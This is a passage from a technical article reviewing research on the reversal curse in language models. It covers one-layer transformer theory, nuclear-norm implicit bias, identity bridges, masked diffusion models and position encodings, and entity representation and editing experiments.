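| 18 | 0.823 | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.975 |

These scores are slightly inflated, because Wang and Sun reported the best test result from any point in training. But choosing the best result could not raise a guessing network's score to 0.8.

When they gave the entities two-token names, with ten entities sharing each token, accuracy fell to 0.0% at every depth they tried. This could explain the result of Golovneva and colleagues, because their shortest entity names also had two words, with about 100 names sharing each word. It can't explain the 24-layer test, where each name was a single token.

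That test differed in other ways. Wang and Sun had thousands of two-way entities instead of 280, and trained for three million steps, compared with fewer than 20,000. Their one-way entities also took part in several facts, in random directions, so an entity like Bob would usually come first in some training sentences and last in others. In the 24-layer test, a one-way Bob appeared in only one position. Varied positions alone are not enough, since Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues also used them. Their networks learned to predict every token of each sentence, while Wang and Sun's had to predict only the answer, which may matter. No experiment has yet changed these conditions one at a time.

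The top row of the table matters most for the one-layer theory because it shows a real one-layer transformer reversing facts about as well as an 18-layer one. Under Theorem 3, the reversed answer has a probability of at most 1/M, however many two-way pairs the training data contain. The result does not refute the theorem, which assumes that each entity belongs to a single pair, but it suggests that depth is not the main obstacle to applying it. The free matrix Y is a more likely obstacle, because a real transformer uses the same weights for every entity, even with one layer.

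## Can a model learn to reverse facts without seeing them reversed?

Zhu and colleagues treat Y as a single matrix, but a real attention layer uses two. The *value matrix* extracts information from a token, and the *output matrix* writes that information into the running vector. Theorists often multiply the two together in advance, because this simplifies the calculations and the model can still compute the same functions. But Huang, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) that merging the matrices changes what the model learns. Ma and colleagues' proof that identity bridges, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", can overcome the reversal curse relies on keeping them separate.

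### Why two matrices learn differently from one

Many settings of the weights fit the same training data. Gradient descent tends to reach one kind of setting rather than the others, and this tendency is called its *implicit bias*.

With the cross-entropy loss, a model that already ranks every right answer first can still lower the loss by scaling up all its weights, which moves the right answers' probabilities closer to 1. So the weights keep growing, and only their proportions settle. According to an earlier theorem about such networks, gradient descent tends towards proportions that let the model score each right answer above each wrong one by a fixed *margin* with a small sum of squared weights.

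The sum of squares depends on which numbers training adjusts. Suppose the link from Alice to Bob must have a strength of 4. If the link is a single number, its square is 16. If it is a product of two numbers, u and v, the sum of their squares is smallest when u = v = 2, which gives 8. Doubling the strength to 8 raises the single number's square from 16 to 64, but raises the smallest sum for the product only from 8 to 16. In general, u² + v² is never less than 2|uv|, so the smallest sum for a product grows in proportion to the strength of the link, not to its square.

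The same holds for matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple tables, each of which is a column multiplied by a row. If the columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the rows are too, the weights in this sum are the matrix's *singular values*. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row has only one singular value above zero. Now let W be the product of an output matrix W_O and a value matrix W_V, so that W = W_O W_Vᵀ. Huang and colleagues use a standard result about the cheapest pair of factors:

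min ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²) = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

Here ‖W_O‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W_O, and σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of W. The two factors have the smallest total of squared entries when they split each singular value evenly, with √σ on either side, just as u and v were both 2. The sum on the right is the *nuclear norm* of W. If training adjusts W directly, the quantity to minimize is instead the sum of W's squared entries, whose square root is the *Frobenius norm*.

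Theorem 1 of Huang and colleagues applies this to a one-layer model with fixed attention. The theorem concerns the matrices that give each right answer a score at least 1 higher than each wrong answer on the training questions. Of these, the merged model tends towards the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, and the factorised model towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

The theorem is weaker for the factorised model. Minimising the Frobenius norm is a convex problem, so any local minimum is the global minimum. The two-factor problem is not convex, and the theorem shows only that training approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a minimum. Earlier work proved that such training reaches the global minimum when there are two possible answers, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for more. Their later results, and those of Ma and colleagues,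 describe the global minimum, so they apply to actual training only if the conjecture is right. They also describe the limit of infinitely long training, which a real run may not come close to.

### From one fact to another

Huang and colleagues wanted to explain why a model taught that Raul lives in Paris may also infer that he speaks French. In their task, each person has two facts, such as a city and a language, and everyone in a city has the same language. The training data include both facts for some people but only the city for others. The model is then tested on the missing languages.

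Let m_train be the number of people per city whose language the model sees, and m_test the number whose language it doesn't. Theorem 2 says that, under some regularity conditions, the least-nuclear-norm solution ranks the right language above every other answer by a margin of at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1).

If the training data includes the language of one person in four, the margin is at least √(1/3), or about 0.58. Even one example per city gives a positive margin. But in the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the right language scores the same as every other language.

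The Frobenius norm penalizes each entry separately. No training sentence requires a link from Raul to French, so the norm is smallest when that entry is zero. The nuclear norm depends on how the rows relate to each other. Other Parisians' rows raise the scores of both Paris and French. A row for Raul that does the same partly duplicates theirs, so it adds less to the norm than a row that raises only the score of Paris.

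Huang and colleagues checked this with 80 people and 20 city-language pairs. The training data again included both facts for one person in four. The merged and factorised models both reached zero training loss, but only the factorised one also reached zero test loss. It still did when they shrank the inner dimension of the two factors from 128 to 4. In the merged model, the weights for the missing languages were zero, as the theorem predicts.

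They also fine-tuned five pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion weights on invented people. The models did well on real city-language pairs, but this is weak evidence for the theory because they already knew which language Parisians speak. Arbitrary pairings, such as a sport with a kind of music, are a better test. The models had to rank the right answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. Guessing among the five candidates of the right kind would give an average rank of 2. The models did better than that in 17 of 20 combinations of model and pairing, although sometimes only narrowly, and Alibaba's Qwen-2 did much worse in two. Most of the models therefore learned meaningless associations from a few examples. Huang and colleagues describe this as hallucination produced by the same mechanism as correct inference. The experiment compares only outcomes, so it doesn't show that the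 nuclear norm is the reason.

### What identity bridges add

An isolated marriage has no equivalent of the other Parisians. The table below shows how this affects reversal for one couple, ignoring the relation for now. Each row is the name the model receives, each column is a possible answer, and x is the strength of the reversed link.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Given Alice** | 0 | 1 |
| **Given Bob** | x | 0 |

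Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires only the entry equal to 1 and does not constrain x, the entry for the reversed fact. The singular values are 1 and |x|, so the nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0. The reversed fact is then not learned, so keeping the two matrices separate does not prevent the reversal curse.

Identity bridges for Alice and Bob require the two zeros to become ones:

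| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Given Alice** | 1 | 1 |
| **Given Bob** | x | 1 |

The square of the sum of a two-by-two matrix's singular values equals the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant. Here, the singular values therefore sum to √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|).

| x | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
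| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

The nuclear norm is now smallest at x = 1, where the two rows are identical and one singular value is zero. The model learns the link from Bob to Alice because storing it with the other three gives a smaller nuclear norm than storing those three alone. The Frobenius norm is still smallest at x = 0, so a merged matrix would not benefit from the bridges.

Ma and colleagues prove the general version for N couples, with the relation included. Most of the nuclear norm in their proof consists of N − 1 copies of the two-by-two norm above. With forward facts alone (Theorem 3.3), the reversed link is exactly zero, so the right wife only ties with the others. Theorem 3.4, which also assumes that the least-norm solution is unique, shows that with identity bridges the link is positive and the right wife outscores every other name, including Bob's. Ma and colleagues also trained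 a one-layer model on ten couples. With forward facts alone, its performance on reversed questions barely changed, but with identity bridges it answered all of them. Its weights matched the predicted pattern in both cases.

The two-by-two calculation also suggests that reversed facts about *other* couples would not help. Each couple has its own block of the matrix, and the nuclear norms of the blocks add up, so a two-way fact about Carl and Diana leaves the best value of x for Alice and Bob at zero. But Wang and Sun's one-layer transformers did learn to reverse facts from two-way examples about other entities, which factorised weights alone probably don't explain.

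### The inverse is already in the embeddings

The two-by-two table explains why Alice outscores the other wives when the model receives Bob's name, but not why the model would complete "Bob's wife is" with Alice instead of Bob. An identity bridge trains the model to answer "Bob" when it receives Bob's name, which by itself favors the wrong answer to the reversed question.

In the proof, the relation solves this problem because the embedding for "wife" is the exact negative of the one for "husband". The identity relation, "the name of", adds nothing to the scores, which is consistent with "husband" and "wife" cancelling out. The model has to score Alice at least 1 higher than Bob after "The name of Alice is", and Bob at least 1 higher than Alice after "Alice's husband is". Alice's row is the same in both cases, so "husband" must shift the scores by at least 2 in favour of husbands. "Wife"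 therefore shifts them by at least 2 in favour of wives, which is enough to put Alice above Bob, even though no plain training sentence contains the word "wife".

Suppose the embedding of "wife" were unrelated to that of "husband". The weights for "wife" would get no training from forward facts and plain identity bridges, so they would stay near their small starting values. The model would then treat "Bob's wife is" almost exactly like "The name of Bob is" and answer "Bob". It would still rank Alice above the other wives, since that ranking depends only on x. So the implicit bias of gradient descent picks out the right wife, but the model needs a suitable embedding to answer with a wife at all. Ma and colleagues prove that a model can apply a known inverse to a new fact, but not that it can discover the inverse.

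A pretrained model has been trained on many uses of "husband" and "wife", so it may well represent them as partly opposite, but nothing forces their representations to be exact negatives.

The proofs of the positive results also assume fixed attention. Huang and colleagues analyse trainable attention only for the merged model. They prove that, from a particular uniform starting point, its loss on the missing facts never falls below that of a random guess among answers of the right kind. They leave the factorised model with trainable attention to future work, because the extra interactions between its weights make the analysis much harder.

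### From one layer to Llama

Ma and colleagues tested the remedy on a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They paired real first names at random to make 100 couples and 100 parent-child pairs, so the model couldn't know the answers from earlier training. When they fine-tuned it on the forward facts alone, its success rate on reversed questions stayed near zero.

Plain identity bridges such as "The name of Bob is Bob" made no difference. The model improved only after Ma and colleagues replaced them with sentences like "The husband of Bob's wife is Bob", and it improved much more when they added another version of the forward fact.

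| Training sentences, besides "The husband of Alice is Bob" | Success on "The name of Bob's wife is" |
|---|---|
| "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" | About 0% |
| "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The husband of Bob's wife is Bob" | 6% |
| The same two, plus "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" | Nearly 40% |

The parent-child pairs also reached nearly 40%. The abstract gives 50% as the main result. Guessing a wife at random would be right about 1% of the time, so even the lower figure shows that the model had learned a good deal about the reversed facts.

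In the one-layer theory, the plain and rewritten bridges are the same input, because "husband" and "wife" have opposite embeddings and "the husband of Bob's wife" therefore reduces to "Bob". Llama treated them as different inputs, and they led to very different results, so the theory's prediction clearly failed. Within a few steps of training, the models in all three conditions answered "The name of Bob's wife is" with "Bob" every time, copying the name in the question. With plain bridges, the model never stopped doing this. A one-layer model would make the same mistake if its embedding for "wife" were not the negative of its embedding for "husband", which may explain why the prediction failed.

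The added sentence, "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", discourages copying because it repeats the forward fact in a form where the name after "The name of" is not the answer. Without it, the model can answer every training question that starts with "The name of" correctly by repeating the name that follows. In the one-layer theory, the sentence reduces to "Alice's husband is Bob" and so should be unnecessary, but adding it raised accuracy from 6% to nearly 40%.

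The length of the names mattered even more. When Ma and colleagues used short numbers such as "34", which take one or two tokens, the success rate reached 100%. It was nearly 40%, as shown in the table, for ordinary names such as Alice, which take two or three tokens, and 7% for longer names such as Annaliese, which take three to five. The theory assumes that every entity is a single token, so Llama's results matched the theorem best when the data was closest to meeting that assumption. The training curves fit this too. During the first 300 steps, the model learned to produce the later tokens of the answers but got no whole answer right, so the first token seems to have been the difficult one. The remaining tokens are easy to predict once the first has narrowed down the name.

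As the model's success rate on the reversed questions climbed from zero towards 40%, its loss on them barely fell, which means that it often ranked the right token first by only a small margin. Its success rate also fluctuated during training, which Ma and colleagues attribute to these small margins. They chose the best combination from six learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, so the results reflect some tuning. They also kept the sentences about each couple together in the same training batch, which the theory doesn't require.

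A more serious concern is that strong weight decay could itself produce the effect that the theorem attributes to gradient descent alone. Weight decay on the value and output matrices reduces the sum of their squared entries, which favors a product with a small nuclear norm. The experiment can't separate the two causes because it tried only strengths of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, whereas 0.1 or less is common in language-model training. It also used AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover. The rise from zero to 40% shows that Llama responds to identity bridges in a suitable form, but not that the nuclear norm is responsible.

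### Is the rewritten bridge already training in reverse?

Rewriting is needed, but none of the new sentences gives away the answer by naming Bob and then Alice. For example, "The husband of Bob's wife is Bob" is true of any man married to a woman, so someone could write it without knowing whom Bob had married.

In the data, the sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" makes Alice a target of prediction. This meets the condition for reversal that Coda-Forno and colleagues identified, so Ma and colleagues' success is consistent with it. But the plain bridges included the same sentence and failed, so making Alice a target isn't enough, though it may be necessary.

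The rewriting adds training on the phrase "Bob's wife". The model learns that the husband of Alice is Bob and that the husband of Bob's wife is Bob. It also learns Alice's name, but not the name of Bob's wife. Ma and colleagues point out that this is the Raul in Paris problem in another form. The model sees both facts for Alice, as it did for the people whose language it was given, but only one for "Bob's wife", as it did for Raul. The simplest solution gives Alice and "Bob's wife" the same name. With one complete and one incomplete case, the formula in Theorem 2 gives a margin of at least 1, which agrees with x = 1 in the two-by-two table.

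On this account, the model infers that "Bob's wife" is Alice because both have Bob as their husband, rather than recalling the fact backwards. This works for marriage because the relation is one-to-one. If Bob had two daughters, "The father of Bob's daughter is Bob" would fit either of them, so the model couldn't infer which name to give.

The rewritten bridges do train the reverse *relation*. Each one pairs "wife" with Bob and shows that "husband" is the inverse of "wife". The one-layer model gets this information from its embeddings, while Llama gets it from both the new sentences and whatever it learned in pretraining. So Llama has not learned to reverse facts from just forward sentences and sentences that only repeat a name.

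A mirror-image sentence, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", would come closer to ordinary reverse training. If the model first worked out that Alice's husband is Bob, it would then have to get from Bob to Alice, which is the reversed fact. But it could also copy "Alice" from the question, and Llama learned that kind of copying within a few training steps. A high score would not show which method the model had used.

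One way to test the proposed mechanism would be to leave out "The name of Alice is Alice" and keep everything else. If reversal works because Llama gives "Bob's wife" the name it has learned for Alice, it should fail without that sentence. If reversal still succeeded, something else would have to explain it, perhaps what Llama already knew about husbands and wives.

The rewritten bridge also saves less work than the plain one. To write "The husband of Bob's wife is Bob", someone has to find Bob in the forward fact and know that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". They could then use the same information to write "Bob's wife is Alice" directly.

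## What else could explain the failure to reverse facts?

Weight asymmetry describes which weights change when a model trains on "Alice's husband is Bob". Other researchers attribute the failure to the left-to-right training task, how attention handles position, or how a transformer represents an entity. These explanations overlap, but they suggest different remedies, and how well each remedy works helps to tell them apart.

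### The training objective

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) made the first attempt to trace part of the failure to the training objective. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, turned the idea into a general argument about probability. For a text of two tokens, x₁ and x₂, there are two ways to break up the probability of the whole:

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₁) = p(x₁ | x₂) · p(x₂)

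A *factorization* writes the probability of a text as a product of predictions, one for each token. A text of D tokens has D! factorizations, one for every order in which a model could predict the tokens. Left-to-right training uses only one. Its loss contains p(x₂ | x₁) but not p(x₁ | x₂), so a network can fit its training data perfectly and still be very bad at predicting x₁ from x₂.

The reversed probabilities follow from the forward ones by Bayes' rule. To find Bob's wife, a program could fill in the blank in "…'s husband is" with every woman's name and see which one makes "Bob" a likely next word. So the model holds the information, but a single pass through the network doesn't carry out this search.

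Kitouni and colleagues' argument also predicts that two obvious remedies will fail. One is to train on every sentence backwards as well. Reversing the tokens turns "Daphne Barrington" into "Barrington Daphne", which is not the order in which the model has to write the name. The other is to blank out a fixed share of the tokens and have the model fill them in, as Google's BERT does with 15%. Part of a long name then usually stays visible, so the model rarely has to produce the whole name from the rest of the sentence. Kitouni and colleagues instead drew a new masking rate, anywhere from 0 to 100%, for each text. They tested the methods on invented pairs and on facts from Wikipedia articles:

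| Training method | Invented pairs, forward | Invented pairs, reversed | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100% | 0% | 14% | 4.3% |
| Left to right, plus backward copies | 100% | 0% | – | – |
| Fixed masking rate | 21% | 22% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Random masking rate | 100% | 100% | 11% | 7.9% |

The invented pairs match the prediction exactly. On Wikipedia, random masking helped much less, and it cost some accuracy in the forward direction.

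This explanation is largely compatible with weight asymmetry. In the one-layer model of Zhu, Huang and colleagues, row B stays at zero because the loss has no term for predicting Alice after Bob. The objective determines which predictions produce a gradient, and those gradients make the weights asymmetric. But the left-to-right objective can't be the full explanation. Ma and colleagues kept it when they added identity bridges, and Llama still learned to answer some reversed questions about facts it had seen in only one direction.

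Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, report a clearer exception. They trained 12-layer left-to-right transformers on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. For half of the families, they left out every "father" and "mother" fact but kept the "son" and "daughter" facts. To name Carl's father, the model had to use a sentence that gave Carl as somebody's son. Kim and colleagues tried nine strengths of weight decay, with three runs at each, and all 27 models learned the training data perfectly. Below a strength of 1.0, none could work out the missing parents. Above it, some got nearly all of them right while others still failed, even at the same strength. (The failures were not total. Each family shares a surname and has three fathers, so a model could score about a third by picking one of them at random.)

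All 27 models had the same objective and data, so something else must explain their differences. Strong weight decay favors a small nuclear norm, at least in the one-layer model, which would fit Ma and colleagues' theory. But Kim and colleagues did not test that link, and it wouldn't explain why the random seed mattered so much.

### Why filling in blanks is not enough

Masked diffusion models reverse facts much better than left-to-right models. The usual explanation is their training objective, since filling in "[blank] is B" for the fact "A is B" trains them to predict A from B.

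*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out a gap in this explanation. The training example teaches the model to put A in the first position when B is in the third, but the reversed prompt, "B is [blank]", requires A in the third position when B is in the first. These are different inputs, and the loss doesn't prevent a network from handling one perfectly while performing at chance on the other.

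According to the paper, the network's structure closes the gap. In a one-layer model, B adds the following amount to the logit of A at the blank:

(attention from the blank to B) × Y_BA

Training on "[blank] is B" strengthens Y_BA, the link from B to A. Most current language models use position only to decide where attention goes, so this entry of Y is the same whether B comes before or after the blank. The model can therefore use it for the reversed prompt too, as long as the blank still attends to B from the other side.

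Whether it does depends on how the model encodes position. The most common method, *rotary position embedding* (RoPE), rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on the distance between the tokens. Let q be the vector with which the blank searches, k the vector that B offers for comparison, and R(Δ) the rotation for a distance of Δ. The two attention scores are then

forward: qᵀR(Δ)k  reversed: qᵀR(−Δ)k

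RoPE rotates the dimensions in pairs, each at its own speed. The fast pairs turn so far that the two scores have little in common, but the slow pairs barely move. By Theorem 4.3, the expected correlation between the scores is at least the average of cos(2Δθ) over all the speeds θ. In "[blank] is B" the distance Δ is 2, and with the usual speeds the bound is about 0.75. It never drops below 0.337 up to a distance of 50. So a token that attracts attention from one side tends to attract it from the other side too. The proof assumes that, within each pair of dimensions, B's vector varies at least as much along the direction of q as across it. The paper describes this as an idealization, and nobody has established that it holds for real models.

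Theorem 4.5 then shows that a small training step on the forward prompt also reduces the loss on the reversed one, when the step changes only B's links to possible answers. The gradient for those links is B's attention weight times a list of the model's probabilities for each answer, with 1 subtracted at the correct answer, A. For both prompts, this list is negative at A and positive everywhere else, so the dot product of the two gradients is always positive. With ten equally likely answers, each list has −0.9 at A and 0.1 in the other nine places. Their dot product is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, before multiplying by the two attention weights. The theorem covers only one small step on one part of the weights, and doesn't establish how accurate the model will end up.

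The paper tested the theory on one-layer models that learned pairs of letters, such as d and D, in sequences padded with zeros. In training, the lowercase letter always came first, and the model later had to predict it after seeing the capital. The experiment compared three ways of encoding position, including ALiBi and absolute position embeddings. ALiBi only adds a term for distance to each attention score, so the theory predicts perfect correlation between the two directions. Absolute position embeddings become part of the token's own vector, so the capital no longer has a single link to the lowercase letter that works in every position.

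| Model | Length 10, forward | Length 10, reversed | Length 20, forward | Length 20, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% | 97.8% | 27.8% |
| Masked, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| Masked, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Left to right | 99.8% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The three masked models had the same objective and data, so the objective can't explain why one reversed 11.5% of the pairs and another 99.8%. The models rank in the order the theory predicts. But the task contains no relations. A model that answered "d" whenever it saw "D" would score perfectly, and in ordinary language the same rule would turn "Alice likes Bob" into "Bob likes Alice". The paper doesn't explain how a model learns which relations can be reversed.

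### Do the predictions hold in large masked models?

The paper also fine-tuned two large masked diffusion models, LLaDA (8 billion weights) and Dream (7 billion), on facts in one direction, together with three left-to-right models. They scored as follows on the reversed questions:

| Training facts | LLaDA | Dream | Llama 3.1 | Qwen-2.5 | Qwen-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 48.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
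| Child to parent | 43.7% | 54.0% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| T-REx (mixed relations) | 81.5% | 35.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

In both masked models, the attention scores for the forward and reversed directions were positively correlated, and the gradients were broadly aligned even when calculated over all the trainable weights. The probability of the correct reversed answer rose during fine-tuning, though in LLaDA it stayed below that of the forward answer. The pattern was weaker in Dream, perhaps because Dream began as a left-to-right model.

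So the ingredients of the one-layer theory are present in much deeper networks. Their presence is weaker evidence than the one-layer experiment, which changed the position encoding and observed the effect on reversal. In LLaDA and Dream, the paper only measured the ingredients, so they may accompany successful reversal without causing it. The parents and children are also real people, who may appear in the models' pretraining data.

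He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found that masked diffusion models can still fail badly at reversing facts. They trained LLaDA on parent-child facts and got 92% on forward questions and 47% on "Who is B's child?", much like the results above. But after training on companies and their chief executives, LLaDA named the executive 84% of the time and the company 0.3%.

The training method probably explains much of this. He and colleagues first trained LLaDA for three passes over plain statements with random masking, then for 50 passes over questions and answers with only the answer masked. In the second stage, LLaDA never had to predict a company from its chief executive, so training was again one-way. Every answer in that stage was also a person's name, whereas the answer to the reversed question is a company. With parents and children, both answers are people, which may be why LLaDA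 reversed those facts better.

Wording mattered as well. After LLaDA had learned "A's parent is whom?", it scored only 24% on "Whose child is A?", which keeps the order and has the same answer. It scored higher on one of the reversed questions. These results suggest that word order and a misunderstanding of inverse relations can both contribute to the failure, although Zhu, Liu and colleagues attributed it to word order and ruled out misunderstanding. The company facts fit their view better, since rewording lowered accuracy there by only six points, while reversal lowered it to almost nothing.

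### Is Bob the same entity in both roles?

Wang and Sun conjecture that the reversal curse is a case of the *binding problem*, an old question in cognitive science about how a mind combines separate pieces of information into one thing. On their account, a transformer represents Bob one way when it reads his name as the subject and another way when it predicts his name as the object, which they call *inconsistency*. They also attribute the curse to *entanglement*, where the representations of different entities overlap, so learning about one disturbs the others.

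The matrix Y from the one-layer theory illustrates inconsistency. Bob's row contains what the model predicts after reading his name, and his column contains what leads the model to predict his name. "Alice's husband is Bob" contains no information that the row and the column belong to the same man. Identity bridges such as "The name of Bob is Bob" connect the two directly, which may be one reason they help.

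If this explanation is right, a left-to-right transformer should be able to reverse facts once each entity has one stable representation. Wang and Sun's results fit this prediction. Their networks succeeded when each entity had one embedding but failed when names were made of shared tokens. With shared tokens, the network has to combine tokens to represent an entity when it reads a name, and produce them one at a time when it writes the name.

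To get past this obstacle, Wang and Sun built a model based on a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). A JEPA predicts a vector that represents the answer, rather than the answer's tokens as an ordinary language model does, so its prediction is the same kind of object as the representations it computes when reading. Their model learned to reverse facts without reversed training data and without seeing later text. It did even better with memory layers designed to keep the representations of different entities apart.

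When Wang and Sun added layers to networks that had to build their own entity representations, the test score fell from 0.864 to 0.230. Their networks with ready-made entity embeddings showed no such decline, even at 18 layers. Entanglement would explain the difference, since the first group has more shared weights in which representations can interfere. A shallow model could therefore make reversal look easier than it is, whereas the usual concern is that a one-layer model is too weak to stand in for a deep one.

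A stable representation is not enough, though, since the 24-layer network of Zhu, Huang and colleagues failed to reverse facts even with one embedding per name. The JEPA result doesn't isolate the cause, because predicting a vector instead of tokens changes both the training objective and the representation.

### One reversible fact, or two facts?

A model that answers in both directions may have learned a single fact that it can use either way, or two separate facts, one for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside such models to find out which.

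They compared ordinary fill-in-the-blank training, as in BERT, with a second method in which the model reads a copy of the text with some words blanked out and learns to write the full text. After "[blank] is B", it has to write "A is B", so it must predict A after reading B. *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025), which is the source of the second method, found that it made left-to-right models resistant to the reversal curse. Weight asymmetry explains this resistance without any change to the theory, because B now comes before A.

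Most facts in the four benchmarks appeared in both directions during training, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one. For three of the benchmarks, Coda-Forno and colleagues also ran a version in which they never masked the source entity, the one that the reversed question asks for. (The fourth, a hierarchy of nonsense categories, did not suit this test.)

| Benchmark | Fill in the blank | Masked copy, then full text | Source never masked |
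|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract entities, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last two rows don't show which method is better, because one column uses BERT and the other uses Gemma. BERT's scores count against part of Kitouni and colleagues' argument, because BERT used a fixed masking rate of 15% and still reversed most of the celebrity facts. Its pretraining may have helped, though.

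The zeros are the evidence that the model must be trained to predict the source, and this requirement is not specific to reversal. In another test, Coda-Forno and colleagues never masked B, so the model saw it in every training example but never had to predict it. The model then scored 0% on "A is [blank]", even though it had trained on that sentence.

Predicting the source wasn't always enough, either. In fill-in-the-blank training on the abstract entities, the model succeeded consistently only when the training masked the target as well as the source. This result isn't predicted by the one-layer theory of masked models, but it does show that practice in recovering A from B can fail to carry over, which is a caveat in the theory paper.

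The successful models took account of the relation between two names and had not simply learned that the names belong together. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". The letter-pair experiment couldn't test for this.

The internal states just before the answer were far apart for a fact and its reversal, but a consistent operation could still have connected them. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this by subtracting one state from the other and training a linear classifier to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. If reversal worked by adding a fixed vector, for example, the classifier should have detected it. For the left-to-right models, the classifier could not distinguish a reversal from a change to an unrelated fact. For the fill-in-the-blank models, it confused reversals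 mainly with other facts about the same source.

These results are consistent with the model storing the two directions as separate entries, but the evidence is indirect. One prompt has to produce "Bob" and the other "Alice", so the states just before the answer would differ even if the model stored a single fact. The classifier could also detect only linear patterns.

Such a test might miss the structure that Kim and colleagues found. For each relation, such as "husband", they fitted a matrix M to a model's internal vectors for the people in their families. They fitted it so that, for two people's vectors s and o, sᵀMo was close to 1 if the second person was the first's husband and close to 0 otherwise. In the middle layers of a model that could reverse facts, the matrices picked the right person more than 95% of the time in families not used for the fit. In a model that could not reverse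 facts, they did little better than chance. Using a fixed vector for each relation instead of a matrix worked poorly in both models. Since sᵀMo equals oᵀMᵀs, the transpose of the matrix for "husband" can serve as the matrix for "wife".

Kim and colleagues confirmed that the transpose works, but this adds little. The "wife" facts are the "husband" facts with the names swapped, so the best-fitting matrix for one set must be the transpose of the best-fitting matrix for the other. The fit also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

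Their editing experiment is more convincing. They adjusted the weights of a single layer so that the model would name a different man as a woman's husband, then asked about the facts that should change as a result, including who the new husband's wife is. Both kinds of model learned the new husband. The models that could reverse facts usually updated the related facts too, even though they had seen the "husband" and "wife" facts as separate sentences in training and could have stored them separately. The other models almost never updated the related facts.

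High accuracy on reversed questions therefore doesn't show that a remedy has taught the model one reversible fact. If the model stores the two directions separately, changing Alice's husband from Bob to Carl may leave it still naming Alice as Bob's wife. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not edit their models, and Ma and colleagues' evidence for identity bridges in Llama consists of scores on questions. Making this kind of edit after applying either remedy would show whether the remedy had joined the two directions or only added a second one.

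## How can one layer combine two facts it never saw combined?

To say where Alice's husband was born, a model has to combine two facts, but a one-layer transformer has no second layer to look up the second fact. Zhu and colleagues proved that their one-layer model cannot answer such questions. Two later papers proved that slightly different one-layer models can, as long as the training data also contain identity bridges. These models answer without identifying Alice's husband.

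### Two trained links do not make a third

The negative result uses the same model as the reversal theorem, in which the matrix Y has one row for each token and the first token's row contains all the scores for predicting the third. The data now describe chains of three entities, A, B and C. The sentences "A → B" and "B → C" state single facts, and "A ⇝ C" states the conclusion using a separate relation token. The training data contain all three sentences for some chains, as examples of what ⇝ means, but only the two single facts for the test chains.

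For the test chains, Theorem 4 states that the probabilities of B after "A →" and C after "B →" both approach 1 as training continues, while the probability of C after "A ⇝" never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size. Strengthening the links from A to B and from B to C does not strengthen the link from A to C, which Zhu and colleagues call *intransitivity*.

Training weakens the link from A to C. In the reversal problem, B's row stayed at zero because no training sentence started with B. Here, each step on "A → B" raises the entry for B in A's row and lowers all the others, including C's. In the earlier example with ten tokens, ten steps raised the probability of B from 10% to 73.6%. The other nine tokens share the rest equally, so the probability of C fell from 10% to 2.9%. Training on "B → C" can't undo this drop, because it changes only B's row.

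To chain the facts, the model would have to use Y twice, first to find B in A's row and then to find C in B's row, but one layer uses Y only once. If the model is allowed to write "A → B" first, it can start the next sentence with B, and B's row then supplies C. The theorem therefore also explains why chain of thought helps. The argument applies only when the two facts appear in separate training sentences. If one sequence contained both, A would come before C, and the model might learn a direct link from A to C.

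Because this model ignores the relation, it treats "A ⇝" like "A →" and outputs B. It also can't learn the chains meant to teach it what ⇝ means, since they require B after "A →" and C after "A ⇝". So the theorem is right about the test chains, but a model that can't distinguish the two relations could not have passed the test.

### The direct link from Alice to Porto

Ma and colleagues took the idea they applied to reversal from *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, which analyzes a model that does use the relation. The model looks up a row of scores for each token in the prompt and adds the rows. This is equivalent to a transformer layer whose attention weights every token equally. The table of scores is the product of two trained matrices, so gradient descent favors a table with a small nuclear norm, as in the theory of reversal.

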